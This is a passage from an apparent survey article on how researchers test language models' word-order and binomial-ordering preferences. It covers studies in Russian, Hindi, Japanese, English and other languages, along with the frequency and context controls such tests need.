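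People choose whether to include *that* partly according to how predictable the next words are. A model trained with a length penalty, and with no constraint keeping it close to its original probabilities, left out *that* more than 98% of the time in both of the alternations it was trained on. Without the length penalty, separate runs ended up leaving it out anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so a reward that ignores the choice between two wordings can still push a model to an extreme. Adding the constraint slowed the change.

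This experiment mostly concerned optional words rather than phrase order, and it started from an already tuned model. It offers a possible mechanism for Tur and colleagues' result, but nobody has shown that this happened to Llama, Mistral or OLMo.

Clark and colleagues also analysed text written by nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In conversation, most of them put grammatically connected words further apart than people do in film and television subtitles. Placing heavy phrases last normally reduces this distance, so the newest models may follow the weight preference less closely when they write. The evidence is indirect, since subtitles are only roughly comparable to chatbot conversations and many other things can increase the distance.

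### Pairs such as *salt and pepper*

Two words joined by *and* form a binomial. *Pepper and salt* is grammatical, but English speakers usually say *salt and pepper*. Some binomials are nearly fixed, while others, such as *radio and television*, vary more freely.

Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tried to predict how eight models order 594 English binomials. The predictors were how often each order occurs in Google's n-gram counts and an estimate based on general tendencies, such as putting short words before long ones. Earlier research had found that people use both, relying mainly on the general tendencies for rare pairs like *alibis and excuses*. For all eight models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, only the counts had a detectable effect.

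This contrasts with the weight effects in longer phrases, where the models did favour short before long. A binomial has only three words, and even a rare one may appear several times in a model's training data. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have learned the general tendency but not rely on it for pairs it saw in training. Most of the template sentences in the phrase experiments were probably new to the models, so the models could not have relied on memorised sentences.

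If models follow the counts, they might be expected to reproduce them accurately. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, tested this in eight languages. They chose 75 pairs of concepts, translated each pair, and counted both orders in a large web corpus for each language. They then calculated the model's share for the commoner order:

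share = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A and B) + P(B and A))

They tested each binomial after each of four openings. The English versions were "The phrase goes:", "The more common way to say it is:", "People always say:" and "In this language, the conventional order for this pair is:". They pooled the results from all four so that the outcome would depend less on any one wording.

Averaged over the languages, the six models chose the more common order in 73.1% to 78.7% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B did best, and the table below shows its results. The last column is the average difference between the model's share and the corpus share.

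| Language | Chose the commoner order | Rank correlation | Average difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 0.566 | 15.6 |
| German | 77.0% | 0.504 | 20.8 |
| Russian | 69.7% | 0.411 | 24.7 |
| Indonesian | 78.7% | 0.565 | 22.6 |
| Arabic | 68.7% | 0.331 | 26.6 |
| Turkish | 80.7% | 0.634 | 20.0 |
| Japanese | 81.7% | 0.843 | 16.1 |
| Chinese | 92.0% | 0.905 | 7.8 |

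Accuracy is almost the same for English and Turkish, but the Turkish probabilities are further from those in the corpus. The Chinese results look best on every measure, partly because many of the Chinese binomials occur almost entirely in one order. A model can match the strength of these preferences just by giving the more common order nearly all the probability. English preferences are less extreme, so matching them requires more precise estimates.

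Part of the mismatch may come from the openings. If writers use one order 60% of the time, an accurate model should still give that order a probability close to 100% after "The more common way to say it is:", because it correctly completes the sentence. The calculation would count this as a 40-point error. A fairer test of the strength of a preference would use ordinary sentences in which either order could appear. The corpus counts are also only a stand-in for speakers' preferences, as Yang and colleagues point out, since they depend on which topics and kinds of writing the web contains.

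To test whether the models contain more accurate information than their probabilities reflect, the team trained linear probes on the internal states of Qwen3-4B to predict how one-sided each preference was in the corpus. The best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.576 with the corpus values, and a probe that used only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in the state reached 0.522. The team kept all translations of a concept together when dividing the data, so no probe was tested on a concept that was in its training data in another language.

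However, the probes covered all eight languages at once, and Chinese and Japanese preferences are often extreme. Some of a probe's correlation could therefore come from recognising the language. Testing the probes within each language separately would rule this out.

The team then changed Qwen's internal state along the direction the probe had found and scored the binomials again. The model's preferences became weaker. The share of *men and women* fell in languages where the model had favoured that order and rose in Turkish, where it had favoured the reverse. Little changed in Japanese and Chinese, where the model's preference was almost absolute.

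Yang and colleagues conclude that the direction influences how strongly the model prefers an order. If the direction represented strength, pushing one way should strengthen preferences and pushing the other way should weaken them. But large positive pushes flattened the preferences, and negative pushes weakened the preference in the *men and women* example. Any large disturbance might have this effect. Repeating the experiment with pushes of the same size in random directions would show whether this direction's effect is distinctive.

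## Can the test show that a model adapts word order to the context?

Russian, like Turkish, marks case and allows all six orders of subject, object and verb. The usual order is subject–verb–object, as in *Maria čitaet knigu* ("Maria is reading the book"), a natural answer to "What is Maria reading?" A speaker asked "Who is reading the book?" may instead say *Knigu čitaet Maria*, literally "book reads Maria". Both sentences are grammatical and describe the same event, but they suit different contexts.

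Information is given if the conversation has already introduced it, and new otherwise. The topic of a sentence is what the sentence is about, and the focus is the part that supplies what the listener was missing. In the answer to "Who is reading the book?", the book is given and is the topic, while *Maria* is the focus. Many languages tend to put given information before new information, which here means the book comes before *Maria*. Contrast can also move a phrase. In *Knigu Maria čitaet, a gazetu net* ("The book Maria is reading, but not the newspaper"), the speaker puts the book first to contrast it with the newspaper.

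English speakers often keep the same word order and stress the focus instead, as in *MARIA is reading the book*. Anyone translating from English into a language with freer word order therefore has to choose among several grammatical orders, not all of which suit the context. *Translating into Free Word Order Languages* addresses this problem for Turkish.

### Why one pair needs two contexts

Without context, a higher probability for *Maria čitaet knigu* only confirms that subject–verb–object order is more common. *LLMs Out-of-the Box Do Not Generate Context-Appropriate Word Order in Russian* (Shabaeva, Bailyn and Rambow, 2026) reports 1,123 clauses with this order and only 50 with object–verb–subject in a corpus of Russian film dialogue. A model that had learned only these two frequencies would give the usual order a log-probability higher by ln(1,123 ÷ 50), or about 3.1.

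The pair therefore has to follow two contexts that call for opposite orders. What matters is how much the margin changes between them, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = margin after context 1 − margin after context 2

Here, both margins are the log probability of the subject-first sentence minus that of the object-first sentence. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

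| Context | *Maria čitaet knigu* | *Knigu čitaet Maria* | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Maria reading? | −9.0 | −14.0 | 5.0 |
| Who is reading the book? | −10.5 | −12.0 | 1.5 |

The model favours subject–verb–object after both questions, so its pair accuracy is 50%, the same as for a model that ignores the context. But the interaction is 5.0 − 1.5 = 3.5. The model makes subject–verb–object about 148 times as probable as the other order after the first question, but only about 4.5 times as probable after the second, so the context changes the ratio by a factor of 33.

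The margin should change sign only if speakers' preferred order changes with the question. It may not change, because after "Who is reading the book?" a Russian speaker can also keep the usual order and stress *Maria*. Suppose speakers chose the usual order 99% of the time after the first question and 60% after the second. They too would favour the usual order both times, but the interaction calculated from their choices would be about 4.2. A researcher who counted only changes of sign would wrongly conclude that these speakers ignore the context.

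The subtraction also cancels anything that is the same in both contexts, as with the extra *to* in datives. The abstract *Eye of newt and toe of frog* lists several influences on Russian word order besides information structure, including whether a noun refers to a person, whether it is definite and how heavy the phrase is. These don't change between the two contexts.

These influences are hard to separate in ordinary text because phrases for given things tend to be short and definite. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) varies givenness alongside length, definiteness, animacy and the use of pronouns in English datives, producing 36,288 test items. A sentence before each dative introduces either the recipient or the thing transferred. Some combinations have to be left out. For example, *She pilked a ball to me* (*pilk* is a made-up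 verb) is odd after "Do you see Jenny with the ball?" because the ball has already been mentioned.

### Words repeated from the context

The interaction does not remove effects of the context that are unrelated to information structure. The most important is repetition, which makes a word that has just appeared more probable. The Russian for "Who is reading the book?" already contains *knigu* ("book"). *When Context Misleads* (2026) measured this effect in Dutch, using words such as *appel* ("apple") after *opnieuw een* ("again an"). A matching word earlier in the text lowered the word's surprisal even when the text as a whole was incoherent.

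At first sight, repetition should not matter, since *knigu* appears in both orders. But a recent mention helps a word most where it was otherwise unexpected. A simple model used in research on Hindi makes this easy to calculate. It mixes ordinary three-word statistics with a memory of recent words, called a cache:

P(word) = 0.05 × (recent occurrences ÷ 100) + 0.95 × P(word | two preceding words)

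Suppose that *knigu* has an ordinary probability of 0.0001 at the start of a sentence and 0.1 after *Maria čitaet*. If the context mentions the word once, its probability at the start rises from 0.000095 to 0.000595, about sixfold. After *Maria čitaet*, it rises only from 0.095 to 0.0955. The mention shifts the margin by about 1.8 towards the object-first order. The model would therefore pass the two-context test even though it has no representation of topics or questions.

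A better design uses the same key words in both contexts. The researcher could ask "Is Maria or Ivan reading the book?" and "Is Maria reading the book or the newspaper?" Each question contains *Maria*, *reading* and *the book* once, in the same order. Only the first question makes *Maria* the focus and so favours *Knigu čitaet Maria*. Matching both the words and their order matters because people and models tend to reuse words and sentence structures they have just encountered, which psychologists call priming.

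Another option is to measure repetition separately and check whether the context has any further effect.

### Attested and reordered sentences in Hindi

*Discourse Context Predictability Effects in Hindi Word Order* (Ranjan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) does this with newspaper text. Hindi normally has the order subject–object–verb, but writers can rearrange the phrases before the verb. A program reordered those phrases in 1,996 sentences from a corpus and removed sequences that never occur in the corpus, which left 72,833 variants. The team treated the writer's order as the one that suited the context. Twelve Hindi speakers saw 167 pairs, each made up of the writer's sentence and a variant, along with the preceding sentence. They chose the writer's version 89.92% of the time.

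To bring in the context, the team took an LSTM trained on a million Hindi sentences and trained it briefly on the sentence just before the one being tested. They then used the updated model to calculate the surprisal of each order. This score, called adaptive surprisal, reflects both words and structures from the preceding sentence. A statistical classifier used these and other scores to predict which order the writer had chosen.

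The next table gives the percentage of pairs the classifier got right. An object is fronted when it comes before the subject. The other predictors include surprisal without context, the distance between related words, and whether given information precedes new information. The repetition score comes from the cache model described above.

| Information used | All pairs | Fronted direct object | Fronted indirect object |
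|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM surprisal without context | 94.01 | 79.55 | 87.28 |
| Adaptive LSTM surprisal | 94.06 | 79.97 | 88.32 |
| Other predictors, no repetition score | 95.06 | 81.24 | 89.65 |
| The same, plus adaptive surprisal | 95.09 | 81.42 | 89.80 |
| Other predictors and repetition score | 95.05 | 80.99 | 89.06 |
| The same, plus adaptive surprisal | 95.06 | 81.06 | 89.65 |

The first row shows why pairs from real text need a second context. Even without access to the preceding sentence, the LSTM's surprisal identified the writer's order in 94% of pairs. Adapting the model to that sentence added 0.05 points. Similarly, a model usually favours the attested order of English adjectives even without the rest of the sentence, although adding the rest strengthened the preference in 65.1% of cases in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024).

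Without the repetition score, adaptive surprisal improved accuracy across all pairs by 0.03 percentage points, or about 22 of 72,833 pairs, which was barely significant. The gain was no longer significant when the repetition score was included. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that repeated words account for most of the effect of context in general.

They make an exception for fronted indirect objects, where adaptive surprisal still raised accuracy significantly, from 89.06% to 89.65%. But the classifier had already reached 89.65% without either the repetition score or adaptive surprisal. Adding the repetition score lowered accuracy to 89.06%, and adding adaptive surprisal only reversed that drop. The improvement amounts to eight pairs, and all 1,353 pairs in this group come from about a hundred original sentences.

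A regression on the same pairs gives the exception more support. It found a strong negative effect of adaptive surprisal and a positive effect of ordinary surprisal of nearly the same size. Together, these suggest that the effect came from the change in surprisal caused by the context, which is close to the interaction in the two-context design. However, this analysis also treated the pairs as independent. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the effect as structural priming, in which one fronted indirect object makes another more likely. That would be an effect of context on word order, but a model could show it without distinguishing given from new information.

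In a companion study, *Dual Mechanism Priming Effects in Hindi Word Order*, the same team (Ranjan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate the two kinds of priming. They divided the sentences by verb and found that adaptive surprisal helped beyond repetition for verbs like *give*, by 0.12 points. None of the other nine verb groups showed a significant improvement. With ten comparisons, one p-value of 0.01 is only modest evidence, though earlier work had also found *give* especially susceptible to priming.

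In *Does Dependency Locality Predict Non-canonical Word Order in Hindi?*, Ranjan and van Schijndel (2024) returned to the fronted objects. One example comes after a sentence about two airlines receiving notice. It begins with *yah notice* ("this notice") and only then names the official who issued it. The fronted phrase is given information, but it also repeats a word from the previous sentence. The 44 speakers who judged 164 pairs chose the writer's order 85.63% of the time.

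They conclude that predictability from the discourse was the main influence on the writers' choices. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the 2024 analysis left out the repetition score and surprisal without context. Adaptive surprisal also includes everything that makes an order predictable within its own sentence, so the analysis doesn't show how much of the measure's success came from the preceding sentence. For fronted direct objects, surprisal based on just the two preceding words had a larger effect (−2.08) than adaptive surprisal (−1.65).

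Hindi writers who fronted a direct object tended to put given information before new, and givenness helped to predict their choices even after accounting for the surprisal scores. There was no such effect for indirect objects. This finding is about the writers and not the language model, because the researchers calculated givenness directly from the text.

### Topic marking in Japanese

In Japanese, a test can change whether a noun is the topic and almost nothing else. A speaker marks a topic with the particle *wa*, and a subject that is not the topic with *ga*. After "I broke a vase yesterday", it is natural to continue with *Kabin-wa heya-ni atta* ("The vase was in the room"). *Kabin-ga heya-ni atta* means roughly "There was a vase in the room" and fits better when nobody has mentioned a vase. *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses* (2020) explains that making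 an object the topic usually moves it to the front of the sentence. In the vase example, the subject is already at the front, so only the particle changes.

Fujihara, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Topicalization in Language Models*, collected 1,355 such subjects from newspaper articles. They removed the particle and asked people to choose between *wa* and *ga*, with or without the preceding sentences. Different people judged the two versions. *Wa* received 48% of the votes on average when the context had not mentioned the subject, and 87% after one mention.

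The team then calculated, for people and for models, how far the context moved the preference:

change = share of *wa* with context − share of *wa* without context

This is like the two-context interaction, except that the second context is empty. The study tested three models trained on Japanese text: two transformers (the type of network behind current language models), one with 400 million parameters and one with 55 million, and an LSTM with 55 million.

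With context available, the models' preferences correlated well with people's, at 0.79 to 0.80. But the changes in preference caused by context did not correlate, with values from −0.04 to −0.01, so a study that compared only the preferences would have missed this failure. In a harder set of 311 items, chosen because context had strongly affected people's answers, the correlations between the changes ranged from −0.20 to −0.07.

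The models seem to have relied on which nouns usually take *wa*. People who saw only a noun phrase answered "both okay" 96.7% of the time, but the models predicted the particle in the original article fairly well from the same information. Fujihara and colleagues conclude that the models predicted the particle mostly without using the context.

To calculate the models' shares, the researchers averaged the log probabilities over all tokens before comparing *wa* with *ga*. The same shift therefore counts for less in a longer sentence, which may have hidden some sensitivity to context and weakens any correlation with people's answers. The changes in people's answers were also noisy, because only four to eight people voted on each version. Neither problem would easily turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one, so these models probably did respond to context differently from people.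 However, the models were small even for 2022, so we can infer little about current models from these results.

### A newer test with English stress

More recent models do use the context when they score a related contrast in English, which word is emphasised. For *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) wrote 282 pairs of sentences that have the same words in the same order but emphasise different words. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the expected answer is *Phil gave a book to the SENATOR*, and *Phil gave a BOOK to the senator* is odd. Other items involve *only*, *too*, *usually* and corrections such as *Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt*. Pasternak marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

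All 17 models gave the suitable sentence the higher probability significantly more often than chance. To check whether the context was responsible, Pasternak also ran every item without it. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some of the suitable sentences were more probable even without context, perhaps because people emphasise certain kinds of words more often. Scores with context were much higher, and this bias cannot explain the difference.

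A second question for each pair, such as "What did Phil give to the senator?", would remove the bias altogether.

Repetition could still help with some items. The question about Phil already contains *book* but not *senator*, so a model could succeed by assigning a higher probability to emphasis on words that have not yet appeared. This would not work for the shirt example, because the context mentions both *green* and *shirt*. There the model has to use the fact that Sarah bought a red shirt instead.

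Emphasis of this kind is rare in ordinary text, and Pasternak suspected that this made the probabilities less informative. The larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked directly which sentence was better. In a second experiment, random symbols replaced the usual marking, as in *Mary only gave her teacher a $:#book#:$*. Accuracy based on probabilities stayed above chance for all the models, but it fell proportionally more than accuracy on direct questions. Rare word orders might cause the same difficulty, although the word order doesn't change in these pairs. The results therefore show that current models can relate focus to context, but not that they would use word order to express focus in Russian or Hindi.

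### Generating an order instead of scoring it

Chatbot users see only the word order that the model writes. Shabaeva and colleagues studied this written order directly, using Russian translations of film scripts. They gave a model the preceding dialogue along with a subject, a verb and an object, and asked for one new sentence that continued the scene and contained all three. They ran each item three times.

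In the test data, 74.0% of the original lines had subject–verb–object order. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, used that order in 90.1% of its answers and another order in 0.5%. The remaining 9.3% could not be scored because they were incoherent or did not follow the instructions. Of the answers that could be scored, more than 99% had subject–verb–object order. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo varied more, with 83.6% of its answers in that order and 7.0% in others.

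The prompt makes these figures hard to interpret. It described subject–verb–object (SVO) as the most common and natural order in Russian, included an instruction to "prefer SVO unless the context" required something else, and listed the words in that order. A model that followed the instruction too strictly would produce the same result as one that could not adapt its word order. Repeating the experiment without the instruction would help distinguish the two.

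The models were also free to write a different sentence. One original line is *Pistolet ty ne polučiš'* ("You won't get a gun"), with the object first. The models wrote sentences such as "You couldn't get a gun" and "You didn't get a gun to give up", with the subject first. These sentences make different points from the original, so its word order may not be the best one for them. A minimal pair avoids this problem because its two sentences differ only in word order.

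Much of the variation in the film dialogue has little to do with the choice between a topic and a focus, either. Shabaeva and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that checks a sentence's features one at a time, to predict whether a line had the usual order. The object's part of speech was by far the most useful feature. Russian speakers often put object pronouns before the verb, as in *Ja tebja ljublju* ("I love you", literally "I you love"). How closely the object was linked to earlier dialogue mattered much less. Pronouns refer to given things, so the two features overlap, but a model could learn where pronouns go without using the preceding dialogue.

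Attempts to make GPT-4o-mini vary its word order had mixed results. Four examples in the prompt, each with a different order, raised the share of the usual subject–verb–object order to 95.5%. Further training on the film corpus brought it down to 71.7%, close to the original 74.0%. The trained model had learned roughly how often each order occurs, but not reliably when to use it. It matched the original order in 73.6% of cases, while always answering subject–verb–object would have matched it in 74.0%.

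Generation can also miss a sensitivity that scoring would detect. In the invented example above, scoring shows that the usual order's share of the two orders' combined probability fell from 99% after the first question to 82% after the second. A program that always picks the more probable order will write *Maria čitaet knigu* both times. A program that samples according to the probabilities will still write it about four times out of five after the second question, so three runs will often produce no object-first sentence.

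The film experiment therefore does not show whether GPT-4o-mini's probabilities respond to the dialogue. A researcher could test this on an openly released model by taking a line such as *Pistolet ty ne polučiš'*, making a subject-first version from the same words, and scoring both after the original dialogue and after a second dialogue that mentions the gun but makes something else the topic.

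## Can word frequency alone produce the result?

Word frequency alone can't make *the large wooden box* more probable than *the wooden large box*. Language models give common words higher probabilities, and *large* is much more common than *wooden*, but both phrases contain the same words. A model that used only word frequency would multiply the same probabilities in a different order and get the same product, so it would give both phrases in any reordered pair the same probability.

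A model that uses only word frequency would always give a higher probability to whichever of *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim* has the more frequent verb form. Reordering removes this problem because both sentences then contain the same words and get the same probability. As long as the tokens are identical, a frequency correction such as SLOR does not change which sentence a language model scores higher.

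### Where frequency comes back

A real model's probabilities depend on the context. Let *c* stand for the words before the swap, *a* and *b* for the two swapped words, and *d* for the rest of the sentence. The log probabilities of the two orders are

log P(c a b d) = log p(c) + log p(a | c) + log p(b | c a) + log p(d | c a b)

log P(c b a d) = log p(c) + log p(b | c) + log p(a | c b) + log p(d | c b a)

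Subtracting the second line from the first and grouping the terms by word gives

margin = [log p(a | c) − log p(a | c b)] + [log p(b | c a) − log p(b | c)] + [log p(d | c a b) − log p(d | c b a)]

Each bracket compares the same material in two contexts. If *large* became twice as probable in every context, both terms in its bracket would rise by the same amount and the margin would not change. The margin depends on how much more probable *large* is after *the* than after *the wooden*, and how much more probable *wooden* is after *the large* than after *the*. Frequency can therefore still affect the margin through how often a word occurs in a particular position or after a particular neighbour.

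Word position alone can be enough to produce the result. Suppose a model knows only how often each adjective comes first or second in two-adjective phrases. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 such phrases.

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| *large* | 40 | 10 |
| *wooden* | 4 | 16 |

This model makes *large wooden* (40 × 16) ÷ (4 × 10) = 16 times as probable as *wooden large*, a margin of about 2.8. If *large* were ten times as common, with 400 and 100 occurrences, the ratio would still be 16. The model passes the test using only a separate fact about each word, without any rule that size comes before material. It would have no basis for placing an adjective it had never seen in such a phrase.

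A model could also have learned that common words tend to come before rare ones, which is one of the tendencies MacDonald describes in speakers. It would then favour *large wooden* because *large* is more common than *wooden*. The tie described above doesn't rule this out, because here frequency affects the choice of order instead of adding to each word's score. A phrase such as *gargantuan wooden box* can distinguish this explanation from a learned adjective order, because the size adjective is the rarer word but speakers still expect it first.

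### When the two versions contain different tokens

Once a pair adds or changes a word, single-word frequency can decide the winner. The researcher then has to choose how strongly to correct for it. SLOR subtracts the whole frequency baseline. To find out whether that is the right amount, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, used a more flexible score:

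score = (L − βU + γ) ÷ T

As before, L is the sentence's log probability, U its frequency baseline and T its number of tokens. SLOR sets β to 1 and γ to 0. Tjuatja and colleagues instead estimated both values from people's ratings of 1,450 English sentences, separately for each model in two families with up to 30 billion parameters.

The best value of β was below 1 for every model, and γ was always positive, so SLOR corrects too strongly for both frequency and length. Models that agreed better with people, generally the larger ones, needed less correction for frequency, probably because they were also better at predicting rare words from context. The fitted score raised the correlation with people's ratings by up to 0.17 compared with SLOR, but the correlation stayed well below the 0.86 between two groups of raters.

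In a pair with a changed word, the choice of β can reverse the result. Suppose the acceptable sentence has L = −40 and U = −70, the other has L = −38 and U = −66, and both have ten tokens. Without a frequency correction (β = 0), the unacceptable sentence scores 2 higher. With SLOR (β = 1), the acceptable sentence scores higher. The two sentences tie at β = 0.5.

Two orderings of the same words may have different tokens. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) reports that a string reliably gets a lower log probability when it is split into two tokens than when it is a single token. An order that splits a rare word therefore has a disadvantage unrelated to grammar.

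Leaving the first word out of the score can cause a similar problem. Tjuatja and colleagues did this because one of the two model families they tested, Pythia, was trained without a start marker. Suppose a model ignores order and gives *yesterday*, *she* and *left* log probabilities of −9, −5 and −7. Without its first word, *Yesterday she left* scores −12, while *She left yesterday* scores −16. The order that begins with the rarest word scores 4 higher because of word frequency alone. Tjuatja and colleagues also left the first token out of the baseline and the length, which compensates for this effect in SLOR but not in a plain sum of log probabilities.

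### The same grammar with rarer words

If models relied on familiar vocabulary to recognise grammatical sentences, they should do worse when the words are rare. White and Arase tested this with *FreqBLiMP*, released in September 2026. They regenerated all 67 BLiMP paradigms at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per paradigm at each level, and varied only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and the rare ones 0.25 to 1.6 times. The very rare ones, such as *enterprisers* and *gasman*, occur once in every 6 million to 63 million words.

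The table shows pair accuracy for the seven base models, using summed log probabilities.

| Model | Common | Rare | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |

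Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the common to the very rare level, and larger models were not consistently more robust. But the average log probability per word fell steadily, by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, or about 20 for an eight-word sentence. The average margin between the two sentences in a pair fell only from 2.70 to 2.62, because rare words lower the probability of both.

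Very rare words also split into more tokens, which raises the average sentence length from 9.7 to 14.0 tokens. This doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. When White and Arase compared common and very rare pairs with nearly the same number of tokens, the average drop was 2.4 points instead of 1.5.

The average change is small, but accuracy on some phenomena changed more. It fell by 4.9 points for both the agreement of words like *himself* with their nouns and ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply), and by 4.1 points for the constructions that particular verbs allow. In one paradigm about passives, it fell from 80.4% to 65.8%. To choose between *Splicers weren't readjusted* and *Splicers weren't flounced*, a model must have learned that *readjust* takes an object and *flounce* normally doesn't, but its training data contains few examples of either verb.

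Scores on subject–verb agreement improved by 2.5 points with rare words. White and Arase suggest that common words can form familiar sequences that lead a model to the wrong verb, and that rare words remove this problem. For example, the correct verb after *This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants* is *has*, but *sergeants have* is a familiar sequence.

People had trouble with rare words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 paradigms. In the paradigms where the models' performance had declined, the speakers couldn't decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare ones. When they did decide, they gave the expected answer 97.7% of the time for common words and 87.7% for very rare ones. White and Arase also tested the models on these pairs, using Ide and colleagues' yes-or-no question about acceptability. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points, but by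 only 4.2 when they kept only the pairs that at least two speakers had answered as expected. Some of the models' losses therefore come from unclear test items.

Two other paradigms accidentally show how much single-word frequency can affect the result when the two sentences in a pair use different words. One pairs *Julia wasn't fun to talk to* with the unacceptable *Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to*. The other pairs *Rachel was apt to talk to Alicia* with the unacceptable *Rachel was exciting to talk to Alicia*. White and Arase found enough rare adjectives like *fun* and *exciting* but hardly any like *unlikely* and *apt*, so they kept using more common ones for the latter. At the rare level, the rarer adjective is therefore usually in the acceptable sentence in the first paradigm and in the unacceptable sentence in the second.

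Accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.3% in the first paradigm and rose from 77.5% to 90.4% in the second. The grammar did not change, and both shifts went in the direction expected from the frequency mismatch. With the yes-or-no question, accuracy fell by only about 3 points in the first paradigm and rose by only about 4 in the second. White and Arase advise caution with these paradigms because of the missing adjectives.

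### Replacing words costs more than making them rare

White and Arase had tried a simpler version of the experiment in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (March 2026). They replaced words in the existing BLiMP pairs instead of generating new sentences, and tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.7% on the original pairs, 72.5% with other common words swapped in, and 70.8% with very rare words. Across the four models, swapping in common words lowered scores by 6 to 8 points, and using very rare words instead lowered them by at most about 2 more.

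Replacing words at random makes many sentences less plausible, even when the new words are common. Anyone who compared only the original pairs with those containing very rare words would have wrongly attributed the whole loss in accuracy to frequency. The gap between the original pairs and the new pairs with common words is smaller in the September version, but still large for some paradigms. In one, which pairs *Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?* with *Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?*, average accuracy fell from 86.5% on the original pairs to 67.1% with common replacement words and 66.5% with very rare ones.

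### Pairs that contain the same words

That paradigm is one of 14 in BLiMP whose two sentences contain the same words in a different order. The next table gives examples from Warstadt and colleagues, with the *FreqBLiMP* accuracies for the same paradigms. Each cell shows the accuracy with common words, then with very rare words. The yes-or-no figures leave out Gemma-4-E4B, which scored close to chance on that question.

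| Expected order | Other order | Sentence probability | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy could say every guy hides himself | Every guy could say Nancy hides himself | 66.4% → 55.6% | 90.5% → 72.6% |
| Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several | … one museum and Eva passed several big | 62.8% → 52.7% | 91.3% → 87.6% |
| Whose hat should Tonya wear? | Whose should Tonya wear hat? | 76.6% → 69.2% | 79.1% → 71.9% |
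| Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy? | Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing? | 81.4% → 82.7% | 70.8% → 66.8% |
| Each book is there disturbing Margaret | There is each book disturbing Margaret | 35.9% → 35.4% | 74.4% → 70.1% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized | It's herself who criticized Karen | 35.9% → 36.9% | 35.1% → 32.0% |
| Average of all 14 paradigms | | 60.1% → 57.2% | 70.8% → 65.5% |

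When models are scored by sentence probability, their accuracy on the other 53 paradigms averages about 82% with common words and 81% with very rare ones. The reordered pairs are therefore much harder even with common words, and very rare words lower accuracy on them slightly more. Most of that drop comes from a few paradigms, and eight of the 14 change by less than 2 points.

The largest drop, in the *himself* paradigm, is weak evidence about word order. One item with very rare words is *Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself*. A reader who doesn't know that a *bhikkhuni* is a Buddhist nun can't tell which order is right, even if they know the rule for *herself*. In the museum paradigm, accuracy fell by 10 points when measured by sentence probability but by less than 4 points with the yes-or-no question, so much of that drop probably comes from the measure rather than the models'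 grammar.

Ide and colleagues also found reordered pairs unusually difficult, and suspected that language models are insensitive to word order. The results in the table count against this as a general explanation. A model that ignored order would score about 50%, but these models choose the wrong order in nearly two thirds of the pairs about books and Margaret. Single-word frequency can't be the cause either, because both sentences in a pair contain the same words. Part of the reason may be that the supposedly correct sentences are so strange. Ide and colleagues cite *All convertibles weren't there existing* as an acceptable sentence from this paradigm that makes no sense.

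### Controls for a word-order test

When two versions differ only in word order, the main control for frequency is to make sure that both contain the same tokens and that the score includes all of them. Giving both versions the same opening before the swapped words usually achieves this. If one order needs an extra word, as in *gave a book to her*, comparing margins across two sets of items avoids the need to choose a value for β.

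The items should also include cases in which the word expected first is the rarer of the two. A regression can then separate a preference for common words from the preference under test:

margin = average margin + k × (log frequency of the word expected first − log frequency of the other word) + remaining variation

Here *k* measures the strength of the model's tendency to put common words first. The average margin is what the formula predicts for two equally frequent words. If it is clearly positive, this tendency can't explain the whole result. The researcher can add each word's usual position as another predictor, using corpus counts like those in the table for *large* and *wooden*.

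Researchers testing whether the preference holds for rare words should construct the common and rare items by the same procedure, with both swapped words in each item from the same frequency range. They should also ask speakers to judge a sample of the items, including the rarest. If people can't judge an item because they don't know the words, it is a poor test of whether a model has learned the order.

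## Is the preference a general rule or a memory of word sequences?

A model may favour *large wooden box* over *wooden large box* because *large wooden* occurred in its training text. It may instead be treating the phrase like similar ones in that text, such as *large metal box* and *small wooden chair*. Or it may have learned something more abstract, such as that adjectives of size come before adjectives of material. All three would produce a positive margin. Using the same words in both versions controls for single-word frequency, but not for memory of a sequence, because *large wooden* and *wooden large* are different sequences.

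Researchers can count how often each sequence occurs in the training text and check whether the counts alone predict the model's answers. They can also test the model on sequences that don't appear in that text.

### How far counting gets

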